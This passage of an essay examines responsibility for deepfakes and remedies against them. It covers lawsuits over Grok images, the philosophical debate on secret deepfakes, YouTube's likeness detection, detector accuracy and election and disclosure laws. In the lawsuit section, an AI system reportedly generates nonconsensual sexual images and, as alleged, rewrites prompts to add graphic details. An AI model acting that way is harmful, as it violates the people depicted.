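The case against the company looks strong by Diakopoulos and Johnson's standard. This misuse was foreseeable six years after DeepNude. Virginia argues that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent it, which would mean that safeguards were feasible. Companies also have less room to shift blame when one builds the tool and its sister company runs the platform. Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, calls these roles creator and intermediary, and notes that one company can fill both.

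Virginia also alleges that the company marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. If this is true, Grok was a general-purpose tool with a feature much like DeepNude. It would then make more sense to ask about the purpose of each feature than of the whole product.

SpaceXSI blames "bad actors" and says it acted promptly to tighten its protections. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, says this is apparently the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. If the allegation is true, the man is plainly responsible, but on Diakopoulos and Johnson's account his responsibility does nothing to clear the company.

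British MP Jess Asato is suing SpaceXSI in London over sexualized images of her, including a video that showed preparations for a sexual assault. She blames Grok's design and training, and wants a court to order permanent technical safeguards. SpaceXSI denies liability, partly because it says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts." Asato answers that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. If so, its system contributed some of the content, and the company did more than supply a tool.

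Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's main complaint is that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. A victory on that point would not establish that designers are liable for the images users make. Asato's case addresses that question more directly, but if she loses, it may be because of the limits of English privacy and data protection law, and the company could still be morally responsible.

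### Laws on images and laws on tools

The main US federal law on intimate deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate deepfake of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not punish anyone for building the tool or for making an image and keeping it.

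The European Union has taken a similar approach in a 2024 directive on violence against women. Member states have until June 2027 to criminalize making and then publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that provide AI systems, but its Article 50, which the act scheduled for August 2026, is about disclosing that content is artificial. Disclosure may keep a voter from believing a fake speech, but it does much less for a woman in a sexual image that nobody believes is real.

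England and Wales have gone further. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it an offense to create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody shares it. In December 2025 the British government also announced that it would ban nudification tools. Such a ban would apply much more clearly to DeepNude, which was made for that purpose, than to Grok, which has many other uses.

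### The image that nobody else sees

SpaceXSI also argues that reasonable people would recognize the images of Asato it left online as fictitious and implausible, so she had no reasonable expectation of privacy. If deception were the only thing wrong with deepfakes, this would be a good moral defense as well as a legal one. Kirkpatrick would reject it because a forger who admits to a forgery has still forged something, and a disclaimer on a deepfake does not give the maker permission to use the subject's face.

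Kirkpatrick's case of a secret sexual deepfake involves neither deception nor the ordinary harms, so an account based only on harm cannot explain what is wrong with it. Kirkpatrick explains the wrong by comparing it to someone stealing your checkbook and forging your signature to pay himself exactly what you owe him. You are no poorer than if you had paid the debt yourself, but he has made a decision that was yours to make.

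Kirkpatrick cites Diakopoulos and Johnson's election paper but not their column, where they call DeepNude's purpose *inherently* objectifying, a criticism that doesn't depend on anyone seeing the pictures. Diakopoulos and Johnson could therefore say that the maker of a secret deepfake wrongs the woman by treating her as a sexual object. Kirkpatrick anticipates this reply and imagines a program that picks its victims by lottery, so that the maker never learns who is in the picture and may never look at it. Kirkpatrick argues that even if this still counts as objectification, it doesn't make the woman's life worse, so it isn't a harm in the relevant sense.

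This defeats the reply only if Diakopoulos and Johnson must explain every wrong as a harm, and nothing in the column commits them to that. Objectification explains well why it was wrong to build DeepNude, which treated any woman in a photograph as material for a nude, but it doesn't explain as well why a particular person has a complaint about a single secret picture, especially in the lottery case.

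Consent provides a better answer to the objection. Diakopoulos and Johnson hold that taking a persona without permission is wrong, which is close to Kirkpatrick's own view. But they say the taking results in misattribution, which can't happen without an audience. Kirkpatrick raises the same difficulty for the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter, who also writes of persona plagiarism, because the idea explains what is wrong with sharing a deepfake but not with making one. To answer the objection fully, Diakopoulos and Johnson would have to say that the taking is wrong even if nothing follows from it, which they could do without giving up anything else in their account.

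The disagreement matters to people who build tools. One man Widder and colleagues interviewed thought it acceptable to make pornography of someone without consent, as long as nobody got hurt, and saw the danger in posting it online. If he is right, a company could meet its responsibility by keeping such images off its platform, but if making them is already wrong, the tool should block the request even when the user will never show the picture to anyone.

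## Four proposed remedies and who must carry them out

Safeguards in commercial tools can't stop people who make deepfakes with software that anyone may copy. In their longer paper, Diakopoulos and Johnson therefore propose four remedies that also call for action by viewers, campaigns, journalists and platforms.

### Education and media literacy

In *What To Do About Deepfakes*, Diakopoulos and Johnson argue that viewers are harder to deceive if they know what synthetic media can do. Technical experts know the flaws of each method best, so they should tell the public where to look. For example, some early deepfake methods could not produce convincing eyes, so a careful viewer could watch the eyes and blinking. Newer methods had fixed this flaw by the time the column appeared, so experts would have to keep updating their advice.

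Diakopoulos and Johnson also propose a norm that researchers who publish a new synthesis method should include a section on how to detect its output. This gives the job to the people who understand the method best, when others can start using it. But the norm doesn't cover companies that keep their methods secret, and people who make deepfakes could use the section to evade detection. Johnson called the contest between synthesis and detection "kind of an arms race" in her 2020 lecture.

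Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative Propaganda* that most people cannot tell current AI-generated text, audio and images from real ones. One study they cite, a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues (2024) covering 56 papers, found that people judged correctly about 56% of the time, which was statistically no better than guessing. Training and other help raised the figure to about 65%. Many of those papers tested older, cruder fakes, so people may do worse now.

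Teaching can still help. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. But it also matters whether such lessons make people reject real recordings, since a person who calls every video fake will catch every deepfake.

Diakopoulos and Johnson concede this danger, which Chesney and Citron (2019) call the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, liars can more easily escape responsibility for what they really did. A politician caught on tape can claim the tape is a deepfake, and a public that has learned to doubt recordings may accept the excuse.

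Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this excuse in *The Liar's Dividend*, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The false denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video. The researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022. Video evidence may have become easier to deny since then, because fakes have improved and people have seen more of them.

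The column also recommends broader media literacy, in which people check facts and sources. This advice doesn't go out of date when a flaw in deepfakes disappears. It also gives people a way to confirm that a real recording is real, so it should add less to the liar's dividend than lessons about eyes and blinking do. But checking takes time, and Yousefi, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media*, think the volume, speed and complexity of online information make it nearly impossible for individuals to verify what they see.

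### Subject defense

A campaign can defend its candidate by assigning staff to watch the platforms where deepfakes circulate and debunk them quickly. Diakopoulos and Johnson concede that this doesn't stop people from seeing the deepfake, so much of the harm happens before the debunking, especially if the aim was to intimidate someone. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy because staff have to read voters' posts, which in the Buttigieg scenario include posts in closed groups.

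Campaigns could instead try to prevent deepfakes by limiting the recordings available to train the software. ViSmedia, in its summary of the paper, describes such options as more limited. Limiting recordings would not reduce the candidate's privacy, but it would reduce the publicity candidates need, and voters would see less of the people they are choosing between. It has also become less useful since 2019, because current software can imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech.

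Chesney and Citron predict that companies will sell "immutable life logs," permanent records of where a person was and what they said and did, so that the victim of a deepfake can produce an alibi. Diakopoulos and Johnson list this among their suggestions without discussing its drawbacks. Chesney and Citron call life logging "privacy-destructive," and according to a review on Jotwell, a site about new legal scholarship, they predict the service without necessarily endorsing it.

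A life log would work best against a fake set at a specific time and place. In the Iowa scenario, Bernie Sanders's campaign would need only the recording of one meeting in Nevada. Pete Buttigieg would find it much harder to refute the false testimony, because it could concern any point in his marriage, and he might have to let strangers see years of his private life. If many politicians kept such logs, people might also become suspicious of those who refused.

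### Likeness alerts and YouTube's version

An alert service is the proposal that has come closest to reality. In the column's version, a person enrolls with a sample photo, video or audio clip and receives a notice when their likeness, real or synthetic, appears on particular platforms. Diakopoulos and Johnson foresaw that platforms would have to provide the data and that the monitoring would raise privacy problems.

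In October 2025, YouTube began offering "likeness detection" to creators in its Partner Program, through which they can earn money. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists, and in May it opened the tool to all creators aged 18 and over, according to Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*. The tool is still experimental and unavailable in some countries. YouTube's help page and Rijo describe the following steps:

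1. The owner or manager of a channel submits a government ID and a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days.
2. YouTube makes a template, a mathematical representation of the person's face, from the selfie video and from the person's own uploads.
3. The system searches each newly uploaded video once for enrolled faces. It does not search older videos.
4. The person reviews the matches. They can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright complaint if the video reuses their footage, or leave the video up.
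5. YouTube decides on a privacy request after considering, among other things, whether the video is parody or satire.

YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* stresses that detection does not guarantee removal. Since August 2026, however, a match can also lead to a "likeness claim," which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on the ground that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody used AI to make or alter it, or that it doesn't contain the claimed content. Labeling the video as AI-generated is not a defense, because Google says a label does not give permission to use another person's likeness. This rule agrees with Diakopoulos and Johnson's view that taking someone's persona without consent is a wrong in addition to any deception.

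YouTube searches its own videos, so nobody has to persuade it to share data with an outside monitor, but its tool finds nothing anywhere else. Of the eight election scenarios, the tool could at best have caught the parody, the Moulton film and the Warren video, which all reach YouTube. The fake Sharpton arrives by email and the blackmail images by text message. The Buttigieg video is in closed Facebook groups and doesn't show his face, while the Sanders and debate fakes are audio.

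YouTube is extending its likeness detection tool to voices. In September 2026 it announced voice matching as an additional check to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December it began introducing a separate tool that finds imitations of artists' singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). TikTok was testing its own likeness detection tool by July (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*).

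YouTube's system still poses a privacy problem because it has to scan every face in a new video, including children's, to find enrolled people. The company says it immediately discards the data on everyone else and cannot identify them. It keeps an enrolled person's selfie video, legal name and template for up to three years after their last sign-in, unless they turn the feature off. TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool* reports that some creators dislike having to hand over a government ID. Privacy advocates warn that the system could make it normal to give biometric data to large platforms, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes*. Minors cannot enroll, though they can also be victims.

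### Verification

Verification covers automated detectors, forensic analysis by people using software, and records of where a file came from. Diakopoulos and Johnson call it a potentially powerful antidote, partly because it supports the other remedies. A campaign can debunk a video more convincingly, and a platform can label it more confidently, if someone has shown how it was made.

In 2021 they reported that the best detectors could exceed 90% accuracy, but often did much worse on unfamiliar material. A detector learns from examples that people have marked as real or fake. It may pick up signs of one particular program, or of the lighting and video quality in one collection, that are of little use for judging other videos. The column mentions that lower video quality alone can cause trouble.

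Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition, with other companies and universities. The leading entry on the public test videos was right about 83% of the time, but the best result on a hidden set of videos was about 65%.

Later detectors have had the same problem. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from images, audio and video that circulated on social media or that users submitted to a detection service in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on this material than on older academic benchmarks. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

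Even 90% accuracy would be too low for a platform that relied on software alone. If 100 of 100,000 videos are deepfakes and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both the real videos and the fakes, it will find 90 deepfakes but also flag 9,990 real videos. More than 99% of the flagged videos would then be real. This is a good reason to have people check the flagged videos, as Diakopoulos and Johnson recommend, although reviewing so many false alarms would take a lot of time.

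Provenance records help people show that a file is genuine. Content Credentials, the best-known system, attaches a digitally signed record of how a file was made and edited. A signed record could help the Sanders campaign show that its recording is the genuine one, at least to listeners who trust the signer. A missing record proves little, because most genuine recordings don't have one.

The record is also of little use if platforms remove it or don't display it. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video that carried Content Credentials. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers had to look for it.

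### What journalists can do

Journalists are responsible for much of the work of verifying recordings and telling the public about fakes. In Nieman Lab's scenarios, they do this quickly but with limited success. The Warren video keeps spreading after news channels call it a fake, and smaller podcasts keep playing the Sanders audio after major outlets have debunked it. In the debate scenario, CNN airs the clip, which shows that a newsroom can give a deepfake its largest audience if it verifies too little.

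Journalists also have an interest in how the public sees this role. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021), in *Conjecturing fearful futures*, studied 387 English-language news stories about deepfakes from January 2018 to July 2019. The stories relied heavily on detailed but imaginary worst cases, which they argue journalists used to present their profession as a defense against fabrication. The defense may still be useful, but journalists' own accounts are weak evidence of how much it can achieve.

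Worry about deepfakes may also distract fact-checkers from other problems. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including journalists, fact-checkers and people who make political content. The fact-checkers and journalists had expected mostly deceptive fakes of candidates, but encountered relatively few. Interviewees also described AI that rewrote one message in many versions so that it seemed to come from many people. Deepfake detectors don't help with that, and fact-checking doesn't either if the message is an opinion.

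### Publicity moderation

In her lecture, Johnson called amplification the most worrisome thing about deepfakes, because it gives a fake much more power than one person telling a lie has. Platforms can remove a deepfake, limit its spread or label it. Johnson suggested labels as an alternative to bans, which some people regard as interference with free speech.

Software cannot apply such rules alone. A detector may establish that a video is synthetic, but not why someone made it, so it would flag parody along with deception. The clips in the parody scenario start to fool people only after they leave the satirical website, although the files are unchanged. Diakopoulos and Johnson therefore want expert human moderators to judge intent and appropriateness. Moderators need a rule to apply, and before the 2020 election the Carnegie Endowment (2019) held a series of meetings partly to help platforms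 define which falsifications were improper.

A more basic weakness of labels is that people can believe a warning and still be influenced by the video. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

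These videos did not show well-known politicians, about whom viewers already have opinions, so the effect in an election might be smaller or larger. But the result is evidence against treating labels as a full substitute for removal. It also suggests that the Warren video could hurt her even among voters who had heard CNN call it a fake.

### Election laws in California and labels in Europe

California's 2019 law, AB 730, prohibited people from distributing, with actual malice, deceptive media of a candidate within 60 days of an election, unless the media carried a disclosure that it had been manipulated. MIT's *What can we do as a society?* describes it as the first state law of its kind. In 2020, Johnson doubted that the state enforced it much.

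In 2024 California passed two stronger laws. AB 2839 banned the distribution of deceptive election deepfakes for a longer period, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and X and other companies joined the legal challenge.

In August 2025, a federal judge struck down both AB 2655 and AB 2839. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He also found that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech based on its content and went further than necessary. The rulings fit Johnson's account of why courts leave campaign speech alone, and they mean US platforms remain largely free to decide how much to moderate.

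The European Union relies on disclosure. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies whose systems generate or alter media have had to add marks that software can read since 2 August 2026, and organizations that use AI have had to disclose deepfakes since the same date (Tridwip, 2026, *EU introduces world’s first AI law*). Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

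Under the act, an evidently satirical work still needs a disclosure, but its makers can place it where it doesn't spoil the work. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, nonprofessional purposes, and someone who wants to deceive voters has a strong incentive to ignore it. The marks may matter more, because the AI company adds them whatever the user intends. Experts warn that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, according to Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026).

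| Remedy | Main actors | Limit that Johnson or Diakopoulos concedes | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and media literacy | technical experts, journalists, platforms, policymakers | flaws disappear as methods improve; skepticism helps liars | people do little better than guessing, though training helps somewhat |
| Subject defense | campaigns, technical experts, platforms | monitoring comes too late to prevent much of the harm; alerts raise privacy problems | YouTube searches new videos for the faces of adults who enroll |
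| Verification | technical experts, journalists, human moderators | detectors do worse on unfamiliar material and cannot judge intent | detectors still trail forensic analysts; platforms often fail to show provenance records |
| Publicity moderation | platforms, lawmakers | bans are hard to enforce and may interfere with free speech | a judge has struck down two California laws; EU disclosure duties apply |
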